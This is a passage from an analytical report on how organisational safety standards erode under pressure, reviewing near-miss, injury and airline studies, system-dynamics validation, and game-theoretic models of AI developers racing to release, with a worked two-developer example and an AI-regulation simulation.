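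The study supports the MIT group's assumption, in its Shuttle model, that fear and schedule pressure reduce the number of problems people report. It also suggests that near-miss counts are least reliable when managers care least about safety and most need accurate counts.

NASA's leadership and priorities changed only a few times in the 21 years of missions studied, so anything else that changed at the same time, such as budgets or the kind of spacecraft, could account for part of the pattern. BYU News adds that Columbia flew during a period of low near-miss reporting. This is suggestive, but the database covered unmanned missions and Columbia carried a crew.

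The US Department of Defense commissioned CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) to find out how to improve its systems for collecting near-miss reports.

### Targets, profits and injuries

The best statistical evidence that pressure causes harm comes from research on company earnings. Financial analysts forecast what a listed company will earn, and its share price can drop if the company earns less. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared these forecasts with workplace injuries that companies had reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Their sample excluded financial firms and regulated companies, and had more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 firms for 2002 to 2011.

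Caskey and Ozel expected the most pressure at firms that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, since these had probably strained to do so. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at these firms and 3.69 at the others. After controlling for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found a gap of 5% to 15%.

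Injury rates were highest neither among firms that missed their forecasts nor among those that beat them easily, so the pattern can't be explained simply by bad management or booming business. Caskey and Ozel also found that injuries rose with workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending. These findings suggest how the harm occurred, although discretionary spending covers much besides safety. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong and among firms that depended more on government contracts.

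This evidence is observational, because nobody assigned firms to face a tight forecast. Companies may also have under-reported injuries, and if those under pressure did so more than others, the true effect would be larger. Related studies support the same conclusion, though. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found higher injury rates at firms with weak cash flow or rising debt. With Nicole Nestoriak, they also found that injury rates fell after private-equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. The new owners no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, but they also had a reason to keep a clean safety record for an eventual sale.

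Airlines provide evidence about accidents that can kill many people at once. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with higher accident and incident rates, particularly among the smaller carriers. Several later studies of individual airlines found the same pattern, but industry-wide figures for a similar period gave no evidence that safety suffered when profits fell.

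According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen analyzed 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. For every 10% that its performance differed from the target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. An airline that missed its target by 30% would be about 20% less likely to have an accident than one that just met it, whereas Rose's results suggest it would be in more danger. The two studies cover different periods and define financial trouble differently. Madsen measured an airline against its own recent past, so a carrier that had performed poorly for years could still be close to its target.

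The findings of Madsen and of Caskey and Ozel suggest that people cut corners when a target is just within reach and give up on it when it isn't. Many of the models assume otherwise. In Cooke's Westray model, the push for coal keeps growing with the backlog. That assumption may still be right for a mine or a launch programme, because a late launch is still due the following month, while a company that badly misses a quarterly forecast gets a new one three months later.

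The effect of competition is harder to test. When the US government deregulated airlines in 1978, critics feared that price competition would make flying more dangerous. Rose also studied this question and found that accident rates continued to fall after deregulation. If competition did reduce safety, improvements in aircraft and procedures more than made up for it.

### Learning and forgetting

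The sawtooth pattern in the earlier sections depends on organisations learning from accidents and then forgetting. In 2010, Madsen and Vinit Desai studied the learning using the worldwide record of orbital launches, which includes enough failures for statistical analysis. Launch organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly than what they learned from successes.

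That makes the sawtooth look less steep than in the MIT group's Shuttle simulations, where reforms lasted about as long as the fleet was grounded. But failures in a single year can lead a company to build a better valve and its managers to worry more about safety, and the valve will outlast the worry. Launch success rates measure hardware improvements more directly than they measure managers' concern about safety.

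In 2015, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler reported a cycle among drug companies. After a serious error, a company focused more on safety. Its focus then gradually shifted back to other goals, and the risk of another serious error rose again.

Liang and colleagues saw a much faster version in their simulated villages. Of the students whose own house was hit, 70% moved straight away after the first disaster. But 261 students were hit at least three times, so any of them who had fled to the safe village must have gone back to a dangerous one. Even in the half of the experiment where the risky villages paid 25% less on average, students chose them 48% of the time. They could see the odds, so ignorance doesn't explain these choices. But they were playing for about $2.50, and some may have been bored.

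According to NASA (2013), human spaceflight regained its focus on safety for several years after Challenger, and the people who wanted to cut costs turned to robotic spacecraft. By the late 1980s NASA had begun to experiment with the management ideas behind its "Faster, Better, Cheaper" programme, which included the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. A model of the Shuttle alone would show pressure falling after Challenger, even though some of it had only moved to another part of the agency.

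Some organisations learn without an accident. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether US airlines learned from near misses between 1990 and 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger. This agrees with the hurricane experiments, and it comes from companies whose decisions had real consequences. It also means that a period without accidents need not lead to complacency if some near misses are obviously dangerous.

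### Too few accidents to calibrate a model

Critics of the models have a strong argument that accidents are too rare to calibrate them. The Shuttle lost two of its 135 missions. If the risk was the same on every flight, that record is consistent with a chance of disaster per flight anywhere from about 0.2% to 5% (a 95% confidence interval). Calibrating a model of eroding standards would also require knowing how the risk changed from year to year.

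In the worked model earlier in this report, 36% of eroding programmes and 18% of steady ones have an accident within 20 launches. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 95 programmes of each kind and would have to know which were eroding. Far fewer than 190 comparable launch programmes have ever existed.

Modellers reply that they aim to understand patterns of behaviour, not to predict the probability of an accident. They also use sensitivity analysis, varying the uncertain numbers to see which conclusions change. This is a good reply when a conclusion barely changes, as with the worked model's result about quiet launches, which held at every speed of erosion in the table.

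The evidence is much weaker for conclusions about timing or tipping points. In Cooke's model of the Westray mine, a single exponent determines whether the mine runs out of control or goes out of business. Sensitivity analysis shows that this exponent needs to be measured, but it can't supply the value. Modellers also tend to vary the parameters without changing the loops, although a missing loop could matter more than any parameter.

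Researchers can get around the shortage of accidents by studying more common events, as Caskey and Ozel did with injuries. But injuries and disasters can have different causes. For example, a refinery can prevent most slips and falls with better footwear and handrails while its pipes corrode.

### Putting a number on culture

Many of the models contain variables such as "commitment to safety", and it's not clear how to measure them. Companies often use surveys. Researchers originally designed safety-culture surveys to measure how much priority an organisation gave to its workers' safety, so the questions typically cover things like unsafe acts by colleagues. A space mission is more likely to fail because of poor decisions, which these questions barely cover. People may also give the answers they think their managers want.

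Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, argued in 1961 that a modeller who leaves out a variable because it is hard to measure is in effect setting its influence to zero, which is probably the one value known to be wrong.

Forrester was right that leaving a variable out assumes its effect is zero, which is also a guess. But a modeller who includes commitment to safety has to decide how fast it falls, what restores it and whether its effect is linear, and each choice gives her another way to fit the known history. She could at least run the model with and without the doubtful variable and report whether the advice changes. Where possible, she could also replace it with something countable, such as hours of inspection or the number of experienced engineers who leave.

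### Knowing the ending

After every serious accident, experts, officials and journalists look for earlier warnings. Sandman, in *Interpreting Near Misses*, connects this search with hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. Modellers who begin with an accident report are using a history already organised around the accident. They also know their simulation should end in disaster, and can keep adjusting it until it does.

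System dynamicists usually defend their models with a set of tests that Forrester and Peter Senge described in 1980. Some check the model's structure, for example by giving it extreme values and seeing whether it still behaves sensibly. Others compare the pattern of behaviour it produces with the real one. The MIT group's tests of separate parts of its Shuttle model follow this approach.

The structural tests are more useful than they may seem, because they limit how far a modeller can adjust the equations. For example, a model of a mine must produce no coal when there are no miners, regardless of what happened at Westray. Reproducing the known pattern is much weaker evidence for a model, since the modeller already knew that pattern when building it.

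A model would be more convincing if it predicted something the modellers didn't already know. The MIT group came close when it analysed NASA's Independent Technical Authority before anyone knew how it would turn out, but NASA reorganised the Authority too soon for the analysis to be tested. An easier test would be to give modellers the budgets, staffing and anomaly reports of several programmes, with names and outcomes removed, and ask which programmes later had an accident. The modellers would have to finalise their model before seeing the answers.

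### Programmes that drifted and got away with it

Case histories of accidents also leave out organisations whose standards slipped without anything going wrong. In the worked model, if half of all programmes let their standards erode, two-thirds of the programmes that have had an accident after 20 launches are eroding ones. An investigator who reads only accident reports would therefore overestimate how common erosion is. She would also miss the 64% of eroding programmes that have had no accident, which make up 44% of all accident-free programmes.

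These numbers are based on the assumption that erosion makes accidents more likely. If it had no effect, half the programmes with accidents would still show erosion, and investigators looking for it would find many cases. Only a comparison with accident-free programmes can show whether erosion has an effect.

The family-member test from Forrester and Senge's list could help. To pass it, a general model of launch programmes should reproduce both a safe programme and a disastrous one when the modeller changes only the numbers that describe each programme. Cooke did something similar when he changed one parameter and his simulated mine no longer ran out of control, but he compared the disaster with a hypothetical safe mine rather than a real one.

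The airline and earnings studies largely avoid the problem because they include companies whether or not they had accidents. Unlike accident inquiries, however, they can't follow a standard as it slips from one approval to the next. The best design would combine the two approaches by examining a programme where nothing had gone wrong as thoroughly as the Challenger accident was investigated, though few organisations would pay for such an inquiry.

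### How well each link is supported

| Link | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky escapes make people bolder | Experiments with students, NASA staff and the public | Obvious danger can have the opposite effect |
| People recognise fewer near misses when leaders neglect safety | 21 years of NASA anomaly records | One agency, with few changes of leadership |
| Pressure to meet a target increases harm | Injury records from 868 firms, airline accident records | Studies disagree about what happens far below the target |
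| Organisations learn from failures | Records of rocket launches and airlines | Less is known about organisations with almost no failures |
| Attention to safety fades after an accident | A study of drug companies, case histories | The speed of fading is uncertain |
| Overloaded safety staff lose influence, which makes their work harder | Interviews and simulations of NASA | No statistical test |
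| Managers plan next year's staffing around this year's cut corners | A simulation of an imaginary workplace | No direct measurement |
| Incidents increase the pressure to produce | The Westray inquiry | A single mine |

The links in the first four rows have direct support from experiments or statistics, and fading attention has some such support. The links in the last three rows rest on case histories and the modellers' reasoning.

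Whether a loop runs out of control depends on the strengths of its links multiplied together, so even good evidence that every link exists would not settle the question. Caskey and Ozel found that, at firms under earnings pressure, a 10% increase in output per employee went with roughly 1% more injuries, relative to other firms. If injuries also increased the pressure to produce, as incidents did at Westray, 1% more injuries would have to raise output per employee by a further 10% for the loop to sustain itself. That is very unlikely in an ordinary factory, where the loop would soon die out. It is easier to imagine in a mine where one roof fall can close a tunnel and leave everyone else to make up the lost coal, but nobody seems to have measured all the links of such a loop in a single organisation.

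## Several developers racing to release

Within a single organisation, schedule pressure acts as a balancing loop. When the date to beat is a rival's, as it was for Boeing after Airbus launched the A320neo, each company's own loop is still balancing, but the two together form a larger reinforcing loop. If developer A shortens its schedule, developer B falls behind and shortens its own, which then puts A behind and leads it to shorten its schedule further.

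Researchers have studied such races mainly with game theory, which works out what each player would choose given what the others choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own. All the players may prefer a slower race and still end up in a fast one, because none of them can slow the others down.

### Skill, corner-cutting and information

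*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to build AI. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

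Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − m if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here m is the enmity between the teams. At m = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. This rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but often does if they range from 0 to 1.

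In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × m. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (m × n),

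or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With two teams, μ = 1 and m = 1, it is 50%, and with five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the danger completely for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas at maximum enmity.

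| Teams | Maximum capability, μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it can maintain safety only in proportion to its lead, so close races are the most dangerous.

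Adding teams usually raises the risk too. The exception is a race where capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners on safety in such a race, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The rule that the highest score always wins is a strong assumption. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post about a similar model, objects that a developer who spends less on capabilities might get lucky and deploy first. If luck matters, a small safety cut gives a smaller advantage, so there is less pressure to make it.

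Developers in the model also choose only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, describes how one firm's cut to safety encourages its competitors to cut safety too. Armstrong and colleagues call this a "ratchet effect", but they calculate only where it stops.

### When leaders and laggards take risks

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the gap between the teams never changes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let a laggard catch up in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a draft they marked as preliminary. They had rival states in mind, but much of the logic also applies to companies.

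In this model, two players have knowledge levels from 1 to 3, and in each period each player has some chance of moving up a level. A player can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster. A less powerful version is safer because the player understands it better. At level 3, the technology is safe and works every time. A disaster reduces both players' payoffs by 1, and losing reduces a player's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on the enmity between the players.

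A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or little to fear from losing. The danger is then lower while one player is clearly ahead and rises if the other catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys something it doesn't yet understand, because this is its only chance to win. Catching up then makes the race safer, since the laggard no longer needs to gamble. A reckless laggard can also make the leader hurry, partly because the leader can prevent the laggard's gamble by winning first.

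Making a technology safer can lead to more disasters. In one example with low enmity, both players always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both players to deploy a version they had been avoiding. Larger improvements eventually reduce the overall danger, because the players are already using the powerful version and can't respond by taking more risk.

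These results describe the safest equilibrium for each set of numbers. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that real rivals may fail to coordinate on it, so they may be less cautious than the players in these examples.

### More developers and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

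Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. Extra resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but they increase it when there are many. A government that limited every firm's computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous, even though the same limit would make a crowded one safer.

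Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs racing each other take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

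Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that labs would choose to race at that speed. The calculation therefore estimates how much slower coordinated labs would go if labs now raced that fast, but it gives no evidence that they do. The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, which would use 0.06% of labs' computing power, compared with 50% in the race. If the rule could delay the result by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

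Labs in this model race because each takes account of only a third of the danger it adds, and because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the commercial prize. Gan expresses the combined effect as the smallest safety benefit for which a lab would accept another month of delay. With three labs racing, each would accept the month only if it cut the total hazard over the whole period by at least 0.083, which is roughly 8 percentage points of risk when that total is small. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

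Going from two labs to four shortens the period from 28 months to less than 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. Halving the importance of arriving first has a similarly large effect, lengthening the period for three labs to 29 months. This supports the forum post's objection that winner-takes-all models exaggerate the pressure.

Delay is valuable in this model only because safety research keeps producing knowledge in the meantime. A year of that research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If the research produced nothing, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would be to go at full speed.

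### Releasing before a rival

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, models two firms choosing when to release products that become better and safer with time. The first to release takes most of the market. In the main example, its share is 70%, and the two rivals release at time 0.38, in arbitrary units. A firm with no rival would release at 2.40, and the best time for society would be 2.64.

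At a release date of 0.38, releasing a poor product first has exactly the same payoff as releasing a good one second. If both firms planned a later date, either could gain by releasing slightly before the other. Adding more firms pushes the date earlier, because the followers have to share the remaining 30%. With three firms, Qi's formula gives a release date of about 0.17.

Qi concludes that a minimum quality standard can solve the problem, but that a compulsory waiting period makes products worse. Qi argues that developers rush to start the waiting period sooner because they have to freeze their products when it starts.

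The first conclusion follows from the model, but the second doesn't. The waiting period reduces the payoffs from going first and from going second by the same factor, so they are still equal at the same moment as before. Under Qi's equations, firms would finish the same product at the same time and release it later. A waiting period could still cause harm in other ways, such as by keeping developers from fixing faults they find during it, but the preprint doesn't show that it triggers an earlier rush.

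### Rivals who can observe and respond

Companies usually release many products, and they can change speed after seeing what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

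A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that speeds up while its rival's path stays the same gains more, (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with these two gains.

If the firms can go twice as fast as safety (g = 0.5), with α = 2 and β = 1, the hazard thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms race because the extra growth is worth the risk. Above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms with the same technology and profits could race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

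Fudenberg and Koh's result on information contradicts *Racing to the Precipice*. If each firm can hide its newest system for some months before deploying it, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of hazard, pacing survives only if this period is short enough. Teams in the earlier model choose once and can't respond, so they use information only to decide when to gamble. Firms that can respond also use it to check that a rival is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond seems closer to an industry with frequent releases, although a final release that decided everything would be more like the earlier model.

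Models also disagree about whether a worse disaster frightens developers into slowing down. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it doesn't, because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. This makes sense if a developer believes that a rival will release an equally dangerous system next month anyway. It faces the same disaster whether or not it waits, so it has no reason to wait, however bad the disaster would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses does reduce the danger, at least until its rival catches up, so a high enough hazard restrains it. The two models reach different conclusions because they differ on whether one developer's pause makes the world safer.

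### What the race models leave out

Some of these models track changes over time. In Stafford and colleagues' model, players gain knowledge; in Gan's, safety knowledge accumulates; and Fudenberg and Koh's tracks how far capability has outrun safety. But none has a stock of unfixed faults that carries over from one release to the next. Their treatment of delay is also limited. A firm may learn late what its rival is doing, but cutting its own checking doesn't cause trouble years later.

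These models also leave out learning from experience. Players know the odds of disaster, or at least estimate them correctly, and a disaster usually ends the game. No player grows bolder after a lucky escape, or more careful for a few years after an accident. The players resemble the manager in the first section who knowingly trades safety for schedule, rather than Vaughan's sincere engineers.

The system-dynamics models have these features but no rival. Adding a second developer to the worked model of eroding standards brings the two together.

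### Six rounds between two developers

This extension is illustrative, and its numbers don't describe any real company. Both developers start with a launch standard e of 0.5 and carry 10 open hazards into each release. As before, every release adds 10 hazards, and the developer fixes a share e of all that are then open. A release now takes

4 + 8e months,

made up of 4 months to build the product and 8e months to check it. At first this comes to 8 months. In each round, both developers cut their interval to 5% less than the rival's last one.

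| Round | Months between releases | Launch standard, e | Level at which hazard settles | Expected accidents per year, each developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.0 | 0.500 | 10.0 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0.403 | 14.8 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.315 | 21.8 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 0.235 | 32.5 | 0.065 |

After six rounds, neither developer is ahead. Once its hazard has settled, each can expect about 4.4 times as many accidents a year as at the start, because an accident at any one release is 3.2 times as likely and it releases 36% more often.

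The interval has shortened by about a quarter, but checking time has fallen by more than half, from 4 months to 1.9. Building always takes 4 months, so each cut comes entirely out of checking, and the same percentage cut in the interval takes a growing share of the remaining checking time. The first round reduces e by 10% and the sixth by 14%. If the race continued, the thirteenth round would leave about three days for checks.

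Open hazards build up gradually after the standard falls. At the sixth release, each developer has about 22.5. If the race stopped there and e stayed at 0.235, the backlog would eventually level off at about 32.5, but it would take another five releases, or about two and a half years, to come within 10% of that level. A developer that judged the effects of racing at the sixth release would underestimate them.

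Normalisation makes the race faster. Suppose both developers also decide after each uneventful release that they can check 5% less, as the single organisation did in the original model. Each is then ready sooner, so its rival has a shorter interval to beat. Over six releases, normalisation alone would double the expected number of accidents per year, racing alone would multiply it by 4.4, and the two together would multiply it by 8.3.

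### A shared minimum standard

If both developers have to keep e at or above 0.4, the race stops in the third round, at 7.2 months between releases. The hazard settles at 15, and expected accidents per year rise to 1.7 times their original level instead of 4.4 times. Neither developer gives up its position, because the rule applies to both. A standard of 0.5 would prevent the race altogether, but releases would stay 8 months apart.

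Developers could still compete by building faster. If they kept e at 0.4 but cut building time until the interval fell to 5.9 months, they would have about twice the original number of accidents per year. Labs in Gan's model also respond this way. When a rule makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but it would fall further if the labs kept their old speed.

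Enforcing the standard is harder than setting it. A regulator can't measure e directly because it can't count undiscovered hazards. It could instead require 3.2 months of checking, the time needed to reach e = 0.4, but a developer under pressure might use that time badly.

### If checking doesn't absorb the whole cut

The figure of 4.4 depends on the assumption that building time is fixed. The next table keeps the interval at 5.9 months and varies what the developers cut.

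| What the developers cut | Launch standard, e | Level at which hazard settles | Expected accidents per year, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking only | 0.235 | 32.5 | 4.4 times |
| Building and checking by the same percentage | 0.368 | 17.2 | 2.3 times |
| Building only | 0.500 | 10.0 | 1.4 times |
| Checking only, with fewer new hazards in each release | 0.235 | 23.9 | 3.2 times |

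The last row assumes that more frequent releases are smaller, and that each adds new hazards in proportion to the time since the previous one. Under that assumption, a faster pace would not raise the number of accidents per year if developers cut only building time and left checking time unchanged.

Developers may still be most likely to cut checking when time is short. It comes last, so every earlier delay leaves less time for it, and its benefits are harder to see than a missing feature. Workers under pressure in the factories Repenning and Sterman studied took time from maintenance for similar reasons. But tools that speed up building would reduce the pressure to cut checks, and researchers would need to measure both effects in real companies to learn which is stronger.

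### If customers punish accidents

Customers might leave a developer that has an accident, which would give it a reason to keep checking. In the worked model, the first round of cuts to checking eventually raises the chance of an accident from 1.0% to 1.2% per release. Even if the cut guarantees first place, it isn't worthwhile when the loss from an accident is more than about 455 times the value of being first. The sixth-round cut adds 0.6 percentage points, so a loss of about 171 times that value would be enough to make it not worthwhile. The threat of losing customers therefore deters later cuts more easily than early ones.

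But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If being first with one release is worth 1% of the company, it can lose at most 100 times that amount. The developers would then go through all six rounds and a seventh, and stop with e at about 0.2.

They would also have to know these probabilities, which a developer can't learn from its own short accident record. Managers who don't expect an accident have little reason to fear the punishment.

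The threat of losing customers should do more to prevent frequent, visible failures than rare ones. Customers will leave within weeks if an assistant regularly deletes their files, but an assistant with a tiny chance of causing a disaster could lead the market for years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that the race for market share limits this investment, especially at start-ups that need to raise revenue quickly. It adds that companies appear to neglect catastrophic risks.

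### If one accident frightens everyone

Suppose that an accident at either company makes both restore e to 0.5, which would reset the race. Two developers provide twice as many chances for this to happen as one, but in the worked model there is only about an 18% chance that either has an accident during the first six rounds. After a reset, the same competitive pressure would start to shorten the schedule again.

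Developers also have less reason to be careful if an accident at one company turns customers against the whole industry. If customers abandon only the company that had the accident, its rival gains, so both have a reason to avoid accidents. If they turn against every company, the careless developer still loses business but doesn't fall behind the careful one.

A scare can therefore make developers more careful afterwards while giving them less reason to be careful beforehand. There is some evidence for the first effect from US airlines, which became safer after other airlines' accidents. AI developers may not learn as much from each other, because an airline can usually read a public investigation into a rival's crash.

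### If a leader can afford to wait

A developer with a better product or loyal customers might keep its 8-month schedule and accept that its rival releases more often. Under the rule in the worked model, the rival then has no shorter schedule to beat, so it settles at 7.6 months, with e at 0.45 and a hazard of about 12. When there are only two developers, either one can end the race by letting the other release faster.

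That no longer works with three developers. If one keeps to 8 months, it slows only itself, because the other two still have each other to beat and reach 5.9 months in six rounds as before. Gan's model of three labs gives a less extreme result. When one lab adopts the slow common pace on its own, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the safety benefit than it would if the rule bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to UChicago Harris, they find that competitors should respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down too.

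A leader also has to consider what its rival will do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the effect for a leader with a small head start and a hazard at which both racing and pacing are possible. If the rival will hold back once the two are level, slowing down leads to permanent safety, and the leader prefers it. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down brings only a short period of safety and uses up the lead, leaving the leader about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The lead is the same size in both cases, so a leader that has time to wait may still race if it doesn't trust its rival to stop.

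## Simulations of AI development, regulation and pauses

In the race models, a rule such as a minimum standard is an external input, and the output is how developers respond. In reality, regulators are partly responding to what developers have already done, and they often act late. System dynamics is well suited to modelling this feedback and delay, but few people have applied it to AI.

### A model of development, harm and regulation

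*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* describes one of the few attempts at such a simulation, made by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues during the 2026 round of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. They began by building directly in Insight Maker, an online simulation tool, and hit many dead ends. They made more progress after writing the feedback loops as stories in plain English. One group then looked for research that supported or challenged the stories, while another drew maps connecting them.

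The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These forces affect "Perception", which covers present and future harms. Perception affects "Response", where industry lobbying, activism and public concern shape regulation. Regulation then limits development in the first layer.

AI capability grows through a reinforcing loop, because better AI speeds up research and attracts investment. Better AI also gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, but those systems are harder to control.

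The public's response forms a balancing loop. More capable AI causes more harm, which increases public grievance and leads to regulation that slows capability growth. Lobbying forms a competing, reinforcing loop. As AI advances, the economy comes to depend on it, which funds more lobbying. This loop is reinforcing because it has two negative links, with lobbying weakening regulation and regulation slowing capability growth. Voluntary commitments by companies can strengthen it by making binding rules seem unnecessary.

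WillPetillo and colleagues mainly conclude that pressure for regulation weakens and is delayed at every step between a harm and a new law. Suppose people have to notice the harm, the public has to care about it, politicians have to feel the pressure, and a legislature has to act. If each step passes on 70% of the pressure and takes six months, 24% gets through after two years. Eliminating the loss at one step would raise this to 34%. They therefore think that transparency laws could matter more than they appear to, if they help governments respond faster to future incidents.

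They also think public overreaction can be useful, because it can make up for losses elsewhere. In the same example, if the public reacted one and a half times as strongly as the harm warranted, 51% of the pressure would get through. But public anger may lead to a rule aimed at the last incident, much as the airline fixed its rudder procedures but not its rushed maintenance.

### The objection about false precision

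Everything in the model is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full AGI, and WillPetillo and colleagues say many of their assumptions no longer hold at that point. The scale keeps the arithmetic simple but turns sudden events into smooth averages. A scandal that dominates the news for a month becomes part of a steady "incident rate". This is a limitation because WillPetillo and colleagues also think visible scandals could disrupt every part of the lobbying loop.

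Critics of system dynamics have long objected that exact numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. For example, a value of 0.6 for public grievance looks like a measurement, even though nobody has measured public grievance.

WillPetillo and colleagues reply that building the model had the opposite effect on them. They had to make their assumptions precise enough to calculate with, and many that had seemed fine turned out to be doubtful. They ended up with a longer list of things they didn't know. They see the diagram as the main product and the simulation mostly as a way to check its consistency.

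This is a good reason to build a model, but a weaker reason to show people its graphs. The team designed the sliders mainly for activists and policymakers, and someone who only moves the sliders hasn't been through the process that made the builders more doubtful.

The builders also reconsidered the model's logic when it produced a result they found implausible. Correcting a model this way tends to make its results match its builders' expectations, so a match is weak evidence that those expectations are right. The accident models could at least be checked against a real accident.

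WillPetillo and colleagues call the result of combining so many uncertain claims "somewhat arbitrary". They postponed sensitivity analysis because they had limited time and tools, so nobody yet knows which of the model's results would hold if its numbers changed modestly.

### Can regulation catch up?

They also built a much smaller model, with only a capacity that reinforces its own growth and a limiter that holds it back. Capacity eventually levels off if the gap between the two turns into new limits faster than capacity accelerates. If the gap turns into limits more slowly than that, capacity grows exponentially, and if the two rates are equal, it grows linearly.

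The following equations reproduce that result, though the published version may be built differently. Let C be the capacity and L the limiter, with C′ and L′ their rates of change:

C′ = r(C − L)

L′ = k(C − L)

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the gap, C − L, changes at the rate r − k. If k is larger than r, the gap closes and capacity rises by a total of r/(k − r) times the initial gap. The table shows the rise in capacity when r is 0.10 and the initial gap is 1.

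| k | After 10 periods | After 50 periods | After 200 periods | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 268 | Grows exponentially |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20 | Grows in a straight line |
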